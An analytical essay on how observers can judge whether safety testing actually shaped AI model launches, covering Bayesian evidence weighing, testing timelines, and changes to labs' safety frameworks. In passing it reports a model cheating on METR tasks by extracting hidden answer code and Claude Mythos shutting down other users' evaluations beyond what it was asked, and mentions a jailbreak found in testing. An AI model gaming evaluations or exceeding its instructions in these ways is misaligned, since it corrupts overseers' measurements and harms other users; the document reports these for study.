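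The discussion so far has assumed that only one of the rival explanations can be true. *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* (Zaks, 2017) argues that such mutually exclusive explanations are exceedingly rare in social science, and that researchers who assume exclusivity can draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. According to *Teaching Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011), two explanations can instead be *coincident*, meaning that they contribute to the outcome independently, or *congruent*, meaning that they interact to produce it. In both cases, proving one explanation does not disprove the other.

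A commercial motive for delaying an AI launch doesn't prove that the safety reason was a pretense, though people often treat it as proof. If a leaked email showed the head of finance asking for a launch to wait until the next quarter, the company's claim that it waited because of a bad test result could still be true, because it might have had both reasons. The test result might even have created the commercial reason, since a model that helps people break into computer networks could expose its developer to expensive lawsuits. In that case, the test would have changed the launch by giving the company a commercial motive to wait.

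Influence depends on what the company would have done without the result, so the email counts against influence only so far as the commercial reason would have been enough on its own. An observer can lay out the possibilities so that they do exclude each other:

- The bad result was enough to cause the delay, and the commercial reason wasn't.
- The commercial reason was enough, and the bad result wasn't.
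- The delay needed both.
- Either would have been enough.

The test influenced the launch date if the bad result was necessary for the delay, either alone or together with the commercial reason. If either the result or the commercial reason would have been enough, the launch would have slipped without the result, so the test didn't influence the date, even if the executives sincerely worried about it. The email proves that a commercial reason existed, which is compatible with all three of these cases and with a fourth, in which the commercial reason alone caused the delay.

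Fairfield and Charman recommend this kind of rewriting. In their example, presidents abandon their election promises, perhaps to serve voters and perhaps to enrich themselves, and they divide the possible mixtures of the two motives into five separate hypotheses. Fairfield and Charman admit that drawing the line between "mostly" and "predominantly" can be awkward. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) add in *Understanding Bayesianism*, part of a later exchange with Zaks, that Bayes' rule holds whether or not hypotheses exclude each other. That is mathematically correct, but the simple two-way calculation works only if the two hypotheses can't both be true.

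Safety testing can shape one part of a launch, such as its safeguards, and only approve another, such as its date, but it can't do both to the same part. An observer who asks whether testing influenced the launch as a whole may therefore find evidence for both answers and wrongly conclude that some of it must be mistaken.

### The same evidence twice

Suppose a spokesperson tells a newspaper that a test result delayed the launch, and that this statement is three times as likely if testing shaped the launch as it is if testing only approved it afterwards. An observer who thought there was a 25% chance that testing shaped the launch should now put it at about 50%. If four other outlets report the same thing and the observer treats each report as new evidence with the same likelihood ratio, the estimate rises to almost 99%. But if all five outlets spoke to the same person, the observer still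 has only one statement. Once the first report is out, the others are about as likely to appear in either case, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1.

The general rule is to ask how probable each new piece of evidence is given the explanation and everything the observer already knows. For the Chilean reform, Fairfield and Charman had interviews with a former president and a finance ministry official who gave similar accounts. They counted the two interviews together as one piece of evidence worth 10 decibels, because the two men's circles had presumably discussed the matter at length.

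For AI launches, it is often harder to spot when several pieces of evidence share a source. A system card, a launch post and an executive's interview can all be based on one internal summary of the test results. An outside evaluator's report is better evidence, unless the evaluator is only repeating the company's stated reasons.

Fairfield and Charman also advise taking as evidence the fact that a particular person made a statement, rather than assuming the statement is true. The observer then asks how likely the spokesperson was to say "the test delayed us" if it was true, and how likely if it wasn't. A company that delayed a launch because of a chip shortage might still credit safety testing because that makes it look better.

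### Missing evidence and secrecy

Missing evidence is informative only if we had good reason to expect it. In "Silver Blaze", the Sherlock Holmes story that Collier uses for teaching, a dog doesn't bark on the night that somebody takes a racehorse from its stable. Dogs usually bark at strangers, so the silence suggests that the dog knew the visitor.

AI companies don't usually publish memos about their launch decisions. In the worked example, failing to find a memo lowered the chance of influence from 25% to 20%, but this assumed that the observer would find any memo that existed. If outsiders see only one such memo in ten, the chance falls from 25.3% to 24.8%, a negligible change. Finding no memo would matter much more to an investigator with access to all the files of a company that writes nearly everything down. If 90% of influenced launches there left a memo, finding none would cut the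 chance to about 3%. Mahoney likewise argues that the absence of a smoking gun counts more heavily where smoking guns are common.

Secrecy also affects the evidence that becomes public, because companies choose much of what they release. A memo leaked at random would keep its ratio of 15. Suppose instead that one in ten of the sincere memos becomes public, along with half of those written for show. The ratio drops to 3, and a published memo raises the chance of influence only to about 50%. An observer should therefore ask how a document became public before deciding how much it proves.

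### Where the 20% comes from

Nobody has a reliable count of how often testing influences AI launches, so the prior in the example is a guess. The finding that officials use science more often to justify an opinion than to change one is a reason to start below 50%, though not necessarily at 20%. The starting point can matter a lot:

| Starting chance of influence | After good timing and a memo | After good timing and no memo |
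|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52% | 5% |
| 20% | 84% | 20% |
| 50% | 95% | 49% |

A skeptic who initially saw a 5% chance that testing influenced the launch thinks it slightly more likely than not after seeing a memo. If there is no memo, everyone's estimate stays about the same, and a confident conclusion in either direction mostly reflects what the person already believed.

Fairfield and Charman offer several ways to deal with this. A researcher can try to base the prior on background knowledge, give every explanation the same prior, or repeat the calculation with several priors, as in the table. A researcher can also report only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors.

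Equal priors are less neutral than they sound, because they depend on how the researcher divides up the rival explanations. If the only two are influence and ratification, each gets 50%. If the researcher splits ratification into a chip shortage, a marketing plan and a wish to please regulators, influence gets only 25%, without any new evidence. Experts have trouble with equal priors too. Bennett considered three explanations for why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since the Second World War. He wrote that they seemed equally plausible at first glance, but gave a moral taboo against their use a prior of 40% and the other two explanations 60% between them. Fairfield and Charman object that equal plausibility should have meant a third each.

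### Criticisms of the method

The most obvious criticism is that people make the probabilities up. Fairfield and Charman largely accept this, writing that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness" and can disguise vague judgments with false precision. No one can calculate how likely a chief executive's memo is under each theory, as physicists often can for a measurement.

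The political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs proposed in 2015 that researchers use ranges of values, or state how uncertain they are about the strength of each clue. In the launch example, an observer might think that 1% to 10% of launches that testing only approved afterwards produce a misleading memo. Finding a memo would then put the chance that testing influenced the launch between 50% and 91%, a range that reflects the observer's uncertainty better than the single figure of 84%.

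Fairfield and Charman reply that choosing the ends of a range is also arbitrary. They add that only the average matters in a single case, so an observer who thinks the 2% might equally well be 1% or 3% gets the same answer as one who is sure of 2%. That seems right, but unlike a single figure, a range shows readers how fragile the answer is.

Another criticism is that researchers can decide what kind of test they are running after they have seen the evidence. Collier acknowledges this problem. In "Silver Blaze", Holmes finds an unusual surgical knife on the body of a horse trainer. The knife is a smoking gun, proving that the trainer meant to injure the horse, if it is extraordinary enough, but only a straw in the wind if it is merely odd. Somebody who already believes that a company is sincere could similarly treat a vague sentence in a system card as a smoking gun.

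In the 2019 addendum, Collier reports that Humphreys and Jacobs respond by replacing the yes-or-no categories with a continuous scale, and endorses their work as an advance on the original scheme. Fairfield and Charman would drop the categories altogether. They argue that evidence always supports an explanation to some degree, which the likelihood ratio already measures. They add that the order in which a researcher considers the evidence does not affect a correct calculation.

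Neither reply stops a determined researcher from choosing convenient numbers after the fact. One safeguard is that the probabilities of finding and not finding a memo must add up to 100%, so anyone who counts a memo as evidence of influence has to count its absence as at least slight evidence against influence. Writing the numbers down before opening the files would be a stronger safeguard.

Bayesian process tracing also faces practical objections. In *Return to the Scene of the Crime*, Zaks (2022) argues that a gap persists between the method's principles and what its users do, and tries it on a simple murder to see whether the literature equips a reasonable scholar to use it. Fairfield and Charman concede that a day or two of intensive workshops has not been enough for their students, whose reasoning may get worse before it improves. Their full calculation for the Chilean reform, with six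 pieces of evidence, is longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered that reform and three others.

They don't recommend all this work for every case. Readers can recognize overwhelming evidence without a formula, and a formula can't make very weak evidence stronger. They think the numbers are more useful for finding the source of a disagreement. Suppose one observer puts the chance that testing influenced a launch at 84% and another puts it at 50%. When the two compare their figures, they may find that they disagree only about how often a company credits a safety test with a delay it wanted anyway. One thinks this happens 2% of the time and the other 10%. They can then look for examples, which is likely to get them further than arguing about whether the company is honest.

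## What can test dates and launch dates show?

Nearly every developer finishes some testing before launching a model, so knowing that one did is only weak evidence that testing shaped the launch. In the invented example, it raised the chance of influence only from 20% to 25%. More exact dates can give stronger evidence.

### Building a timeline

An observer would like to date five events, and can usually find only some of them:

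- **When testers examined each snapshot.** Outside evaluators often publish this. According to miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025 and shared preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7.
- **When the results reached somebody who could change the launch.** This matters most and is hardest to find, since a result can sit with the testing team for days.
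- **When the company fixed the launch date and the rest of the plan.** Clues come from leaks, staff and invitations.
- **When the company committed itself to outsiders,** such as customers, partners or a government.
- **When the report appeared.** Anyone can look this up, but it says little about when the company knew the results.

Publication dates are weak evidence of whether testing shaped a launch. METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, the day OpenAI opened a limited preview of the model, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text first. The date therefore reflects when both organizations were ready to publish. Reports can also change after a launch. On September 22, 19 days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the health scores in the model's card because it had set up the tests wrongly. Anyone asking what the company's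 leaders relied on therefore needs the original scores.

With some of these dates in hand, the observer can compare their order:

| Order of events | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The company settles part of the plan, then runs the test | The result did not shape that part, unless the company was willing to reopen it |
| The company learns the results, then settles the plan | Influence is possible, but ratification fits nearly as well |
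| The company sets a date, gets a good result and keeps the date | Almost nothing, because a pass would leave the date alone in either case |
| The company sets a date, gets a bad result and keeps the date | The result did not move the date, though it may have changed the safeguards |
| The company sets a date, gets a bad result and soon moves the date | Influence, more strongly than any other order |
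| The company promises outsiders the model, then gets the results | Ratification becomes likelier, because changing the plan now costs more |

A postponement is stronger evidence that testing influenced the launch if it comes soon after a bad result. Suppose a company postpones launches for ordinary reasons about once every ten weeks, at random times. The chance of such a postponement in the week after a bad result is about 10%. If the company acts on bad results, the chance might be 80%. A postponement in that week is then eight times as likely if the company acts on bad results, and an observer who thought there was a 20% chance that it does would raise that estimate to 67%.

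Now suppose the observer knows only that the postponement came sometime in the ten weeks after the result. An ordinary postponement would fall in that period about 63% of the time. Even if influence produced a postponement in that period 95% of the time, the estimated probability of influence would rise only to 27%. A company that writes "we delayed the launch after testing" without giving dates has provided this weaker kind of evidence.

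### GPT-4o and the launch party

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. The model was its first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, and staff squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. That summer the Sun Journal ran a Washington Post story based partly on three anonymous people familiar with the matter. They said members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry so that OpenAI could meet the launch date its leaders had chosen. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

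OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners" and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the testing team, also speaking anonymously, agreed that the timing had been squeezed but said a week was enough to finish. The team had rehearsed, booked human evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect limited time to study the results.

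The party is weak evidence, because companies that would cancel a launch over a bad result also book parties in advance, and a party is easy to cancel. The date the leaders set is more informative, because the testing had to fit around it.

However, the team member also said that in April, company leaders including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had agreed to a fallback plan. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. If the leaders were prepared to follow this plan, the tests could have changed which version people received, but probably not the launch date. A rushed week of testing with this fallback may have had more influence on the launch than an unhurried month without it.

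(Employees expected the model to pass, so the fallback may have been for a result nobody thought likely. Only one person in the story describes the plan, and that person's team was the one facing criticism.)

Other testing of GPT-4o took much longer. Outside testers worked on it from early March until late June, about six weeks past the May 13 launch. Anything they found after that date came too late to affect the launch, but it could still have affected the features OpenAI was holding back.

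### When the commitment comes first

American courts have faced a similar problem with government projects. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. Opponents sometimes argue that an agency had already made up its mind and was only producing the paperwork, which lawyers call *predetermination*.

In March 1996, federal officials signed an agreement with the Makah, a tribe in Washington State, promising to ask the International Whaling Commission for a quota of gray whales. They completed their environmental assessment 19 months later, in October 1997, and found that the hunt would have no significant effect. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that the assessment had come too late. The court thought the earlier promise had probably slanted the findings, and it ordered the agencies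 to start again.

*Forest Guardians v. U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service* (2010) shows how hard it can be to prove that an agency made its decision before finishing its assessment. An environmental group argued that the agency had decided in advance how to return a rare falcon to New Mexico, but an appeals court sided with the agency. It held that an agency predetermines the outcome only if, before the assessment is complete, it "irreversibly and irretrievably" commits itself to a plan that depends on the assessment coming out a certain way. Favoring one outcome isn't enough. The same court had a clearer case in *Davis v. Mineta* (2002), where a contract for a Utah road project required a consultant to deliver a finding of no significant impact by a set date.

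These cases suggest that the harder a plan would have been to cancel, the stronger the evidence that the company had decided to launch regardless of the test results. OpenAI's party is almost no evidence of this, and its internal launch date is only weak evidence. A contract that promised customers the model on May 13, with no exception for a failed safety test, would have been strong evidence. So would a testing contract that required a passing result.

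The comparison has limits, though. Courts ask whether an agency did its study honestly and early enough, as the law requires. They don't need to decide whether a better study would have changed the outcome, which is what influence depends on. The government might have backed the Makah hunt anyway. The legal standard also misses many cases that matter at AI companies, because leaders who badly want a launch can ignore a safety test without having promised anyone a launch. The lack of a binding commitment is therefore poor evidence of influence, even though the presence of one is good evidence of ratification.

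AI launches are also easier to reverse than many public projects. A company that runs a model on its own servers can postpone the launch that morning or switch the model off the next day. Publishing a model's weights, which lets anyone run a copy, is much closer to irreversible. Finally, courts can examine an agency's official record of its decision, but outsiders have no comparable right to see how an AI company chose its launch date.

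### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says GPT-4 was tested for six months before its 2023 launch, while testers of newer models sometimes had less than a week. Many outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but their coverage counts as one piece of evidence because it repeats the same report.

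A shorter test is less likely to influence a launch because it is less likely to find a problem and leaves less time to fix one. But a test's length doesn't show whether anyone was prepared to act on the results. Testing times also have not fallen steadily. The table lists some of the times that outside testers received. Most come from miclchen, who had an AI model collect them from public documents and then spot-checked the results. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from SecureBio's own dates.

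| Model | Launch | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | Just under 3 weeks |

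These are only the cases with public figures, and the testers were doing different jobs, so the figures can't reliably show a trend. Still, they make it hard to argue that testing time at OpenAI has fallen sharply since 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reported that the longest continuous access OpenAI had given an outside evaluator was between two and three weeks.

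All of these times are shorter than the minimum of 20 business days that the European Union's Code of Practice considers appropriate for most model evaluations. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, from October 26 to November 13, spanned 15 weekdays. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities and usually lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. Apollo Research received Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its launch and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the experiments would take significant time. The launch decision therefore could not have drawn on a formal assessment from Apollo.

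A company may learn little even from a well-timed test. METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol before the preview and tried to measure its time horizon, which is roughly the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI could hardly have based a launch decision on the measurement itself, even though a timeline would show a completed test of the right model before launch.

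### Reconstructing the Mythos dates

Anthropic did not publish a full timeline for Claude Mythos Preview, the model it gave to a limited group of organizations in April 2026. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, reconstructs much of it from the company's own documents. The post examines whether Anthropic broke its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the dates are also relevant to whether testing shaped the launch.

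The post starts with two firm dates. Anthropic's staff got the first early version on February 24, according to the system card, and the company published the card and the public announcement on April 7. The date when partners got access has to be inferred. Anthropic wrote in the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) adds that a small set of outside customers received it after the company's own staff. At least some outsiders must therefore have gained access after late February and, most likely, by the middle or end of March. Palo Alto Networks, one of the partners, also said it had had access for "the past few weeks", according to SecurityBrief.

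A leak that the post doesn't use narrows this down. On March 26, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) described a draft announcement that Anthropic had accidentally left in a public data store. The company confirmed that day that early-access customers were testing the model.

| Date (2026) | Event | How firm is the date? |
|---|---|---|
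| February 24 | Staff receive an early version | Anthropic states it |
| By March 26 | Some outside customers are testing the model | Anthropic confirmed it that day |
| By March 26 | A draft announcement puts cyber defenders first in line | The leak gives only the latest possible date |
| By April 7 | More than 40 further organizations receive access | Anthropic gives no starting date |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and publishes the card | Anthropic states it |

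The framework gave Anthropic 30 days to publish a discussion of an internal model after "determining" that it posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. The discussion appeared on April 7, and the post's author infers that Anthropic made no such determination between February 24 and March 8. A determination on February 24 would have required publication by March 25, and one on March 8 would have required it by April 6.

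The arithmetic works, counting the first day as day one. But the inference assumes that Anthropic obeyed the rule, which is the point in dispute. Anthropic could have made the determination in February and missed the deadline. The author considers it unclear whether Anthropic broke the 30-day rule, because the framework doesn't say when the company has to make the determination or how large a risk has to be to count as "significant". The author thinks Anthropic probably broke a separate rule, which required it to publish a similar discussion when it "publicly" deployed a much more capable model. Partners had access to the model for weeks before Anthropic published that discussion, but the framework doesn't define public deployment either.

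In the card, Anthropic writes that testing revealed a leap in hacking ability and that it chose the restricted release "based on these findings", but it doesn't date the decision. The leaked draft shows that a cautious release, starting with cyber defenders, was already the plan on March 26, so any test finished after that can't have inspired it. Earlier findings could have, since there were 30 days between staff access and the leak. The dates are therefore consistent with Anthropic's claim, but they would also be consistent with a company planning a restricted release from the start for other reasons, such as the cost of running the model, which the draft also mentions.

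One passage in the card seems to treat the April release as a public deployment. A commenter on the post suggested that someone might have drafted it while Anthropic still planned to release the model to everyone. A change of plan during testing would be real evidence that testing shaped the launch, but the commenter also thought that staff might have copied the passage from an earlier card. The card's thoroughness is little evidence of an earlier plan for a general release, because Anthropic says it deliberately assessed the model to the standard of a full public release. The passage is also weak evidence, and a dated internal plan for a general release would be much better.

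### How a timeline can mislead

Launch dates are often provisional. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, citing the model's behavior in testing. An observer who had seen the schedule in mid-September might have concluded that any later test was a formality. A scheduled date shows what the company intended, but an observer still has to find out how hard the date would have been to change.

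Looking only at tests of the final model can also mislead. Biology experts needed too long for their work on Mythos to wait for that version, so Anthropic gave them an earlier snapshot. It then compared the snapshots on quicker automated tests and judged their dangerous abilities comparable. A company that does this can have the results of slow tests well before launch, even if the final model is only days old at launch. The risk is that the model changes after the slow tests. Charnock and colleagues warn that this can happen even within the 20 business days that the European code recommends. For example, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused far fewer of SecureBio's DNA-screening requests than earlier pre-release models had.

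A quick test can also shape a decision. Before Mythos went into wide use inside Anthropic, the company kept it out of staff coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. Research leaders reviewed the findings before lifting the block. Few public records show so clearly that testing came before the decision. But the review missed the most worrying behavior, which appeared only once staff were using the model. In one case, a researcher asked it to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down similar ones belonging to every other user. These discoveries came too late to affect the decision on internal use, but in time to affect Anthropic's later training of the model and its advice to partners.

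The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way around its safeguards against dangerous cyber requests, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it fixed the problem before launch, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the institute could not verify the final version. The sequence suggests that the test led OpenAI to change its safeguards, but it doesn't show that the change worked.

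Late test results can also affect a launch, especially when a company releases a model in stages. OpenAI kept testing GPT-5.6 Sol during its limited preview, when a bad result could still have delayed the general release. But dates alone can't show why the preview was limited. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" attacking and strengthening the model's safeguards before releasing it to a small group, but said it limited the release because the US government had asked it to after seeing the company's plans and the model's capabilities. If test results were part of what worried the officials, testing did influence the launch, but through the government's decision rather than OpenAI's.

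## Do thresholds set in advance prove that a test decided the launch?

Dates can show that a test result arrived in time to change a launch, but not that anyone was prepared to change it. A threshold set in advance helps because the company has said what it would do after a bad result. If we can believe the company, even a pass is informative, since we know roughly what a failure would have led to.

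But a company can define a threshold so loosely that no model ever clearly crosses it, or change the threshold once the results are in. Both have happened, to varying degrees, at the companies with the best-known frameworks.

### Why it matters when the rule was written

Suppose a model scores 62% on a biology test, and its developer hasn't decided what score would be dangerous. If the developer wants to launch, it can announce a limit of 70%. If the model had scored 75%, the developer could have announced 80%. The system card would report a pass in both cases, so readers learn nothing from the pass. A developer that published a limit of 60% before the test would have to respond as promised or explain why it is ignoring its own rule.

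A rule like this is good evidence only under certain conditions:

- The company published it before the tests began. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether staff wrote it with the results in front of them.
- The limit is measurable, so that a critic and a supporter of the company would agree on whether the model had crossed it.
- Crossing it leads to a stated response, such as holding the launch or adding a particular safeguard.
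- The company leaves the rule alone between the result and the launch.
- Obeying it costs the company something.

Cost matters because a company may do cheap things anyway. In this invented example, an observer starts each row with a 20% chance that the company acts on its test results:

| What the observer learns | Likely if the company acts on results | Likely if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it acts on results |
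|---|---|---|---|---|
| It published a clear limit before testing | 60% | 20% | 3 | Rises to 43% |
| The model crossed the limit, and the company turned on a safeguard it had already built | 100% | 90% | 1.1 | Rises to 22% |
| The model crossed the limit, and the company delayed the launch by three months | 90% | 5% | 18 | Rises to 82% |

The first row is useful evidence even if the model then passes, because a company that means to launch regardless has less reason to publish a limit that might embarrass it. The second row is nearly worthless as evidence, and it is probably the most common of the three.

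But the more a company would lose by obeying a rule, the more it gains by deciding that its model hasn't crossed the line. When the company would lose a lot, the rule is therefore convincing only if outsiders can check the measurement.

### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Medical researchers face the same problem. A drug trial usually measures many outcomes, and if the researchers choose which one counts after seeing the data, they can often find one that makes the drug look good. Suppose the drug does nothing, and the trial has 12 outcomes, each with an independent 5% chance of showing a significant effect by luck. The chance that at least one does is 46%. To prevent this, researchers are supposed to enter their outcomes in a public, time-stamped registry before the trial starts, which is one form of *preregistration*. Reporting outcomes that differ from the registered ones without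 saying so is called *outcome switching*.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked how well this works in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they found the last protocol or registry entry dated before the trial began and searched the published article for the outcomes listed there. All five journals had endorsed a guideline that requires authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change.

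Fifty-eight of the 67 trials, or 87%, broke the guideline. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes, the ones that matter most, and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes that weren't declared as new. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

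So a public rule with wide support still failed most of the time when nobody was checking. The team spent between one and seven hours checking each trial. An observer of AI launches could do a similar check by finding the last version of the safety framework published before testing began, listing its thresholds and promised responses, and looking for each of them in the system card.

Goldacre and colleagues counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the researchers openly declared it, because there are often good reasons to change a plan. They added two outcomes to their own study at the end, and said so. Switching isn't always self-serving, either. They cite an earlier review in which it favored statistically significant results in only half of the trials, although the reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate. A changed AI threshold doesn't prove bad faith, but an observer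 can no longer treat the new rule as one written before the result.

AI frameworks also lack an independent registry like the one that made the medical study possible. Someone other than the researchers keeps the trial registry, and its archive preserves old entries, whereas AI companies write, host and revise their own frameworks.

### The protections for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had, which it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They included classifiers that block help with biological weapons, along with more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

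Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required ASL-3 if the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below that threshold, so this was a "hold unless the model passes" rule.

A threshold appears to have shaped this launch. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on important weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it applied the ASL-3 protections. A sister model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved less, and Anthropic did not apply ASL-3 to it.

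According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to put enhanced protections on its next most advanced model, even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. Opus 4 would therefore probably have launched with ASL-3 protections even if its test scores had been lower. The plan covered only the most advanced model, so Sonnet 4's launch without these protections doesn't show that test scores decided which model got them.

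Tests of the older model, Sonnet 3.7, still seem to have influenced the launch. It had improved on some weapons-related tasks, and Anthropic gave this as one reason to expect that a future model would soon be near the threshold. Anthropic also wanted practice with the protections before it needed them. Very high scores for Opus 4 itself might have required the next level of protection, ASL-4, and Anthropic said it might relax the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

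Anthropic also changed the policy's wording on May 14, eight days before the launch. Until then, ASL-3 security had to hold up against employees trying to steal the weights. The new version excluded employees with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic considered the change minor and argued that stolen weights were not a large part of the danger from amateur weapon makers. Critics replied that a large share of the technical staff might have such access. They also asked whether the company's security had met the old standard when Anthropic decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. It may have, perhaps through temporary measures, but outsiders could not check.

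Anthropic plainly applied extra protections, but the edit weakens the claim that those protections met a standard set in advance.

Anthropic had also dropped an older promise. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Lovely (2025) points out that in 2023 the company had committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson called that version of the policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise also covered the tests that would give early warning of them. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, though not in its main version history. By the standard of the medical study, this looks like a declared change, though an inconspicuous one, made long before anyone tested Opus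 4.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025. Fortune reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions.

The change was smaller than that suggests. A year earlier, OpenAI (2024) had said the old rule barred release of a model scoring above Medium until safeguards brought its score back down to Medium. A model with dangerous abilities and good protections could therefore ship under either version. The new version changed the standard for those protections. They now have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, as judged by the Safety Advisory Group and then by the company's leaders. The old scores also required judgment, so it isn't clear that outsiders lost much.

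The revision also removed persuasion from the risks that could hold up a launch, so a model can no longer cross a threshold by being good at manipulating people. OpenAI now handles that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune that it would be troubling if companies downgraded risks just as their systems were getting close to posing them. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought the change was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before a launch. The change resembles a trial dropping one of its outcomes, except that OpenAI announced it openly in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

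The most disputed clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI does, and so limit how much good its own safeguards can do. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said that competitive pressure really governed its decisions. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it a faster race to the bottom.

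The clause is narrower than these reactions suggest. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering its own requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Even so, OpenAI's response to a test result may now also depend on what another company has just released. The duty to announce helps observers a good deal, because if OpenAI has announced nothing, either the ordinary rule applies or the company is breaking its own policy.

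The framework has a larger gap at the Critical level. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, noted that the company hadn't yet specified them. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. If a company hasn't specified the safeguards before it has such a model, it writes the standard already knowing the test result, and the advance rule guarantees only that some standard will exist.

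A threshold also applies only to the models a company decides it covers. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 around the time of the revision without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Since 2026, observers have also had to check two frameworks, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* can define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework.

### Anthropic drops the pause

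Anthropic went further on February 24, 2026, with the third version of its policy. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy implied that Anthropic would stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put the required protections in place. The new policy removes that language. It keeps the ASL-3 protections as a firm commitment but turns many of the more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow on its own.

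The old commitment was always less firm than many people believed. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival that was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

The new policy also changed how Anthropic uses its test results. In earlier system cards, Anthropic considered whether a test could "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and the answer determined which protections the model needed. Under the new policy, the company still has to address whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it puts more weight on overall risk assessments, which it publishes as Risk Reports every three to six months.

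Anthropic gave two main reasons for the revision. First, if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Second, the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because doing so could have forced very expensive protections or even a pause. The second reason is the same drawback of costly rules, reported from a company's own experience.

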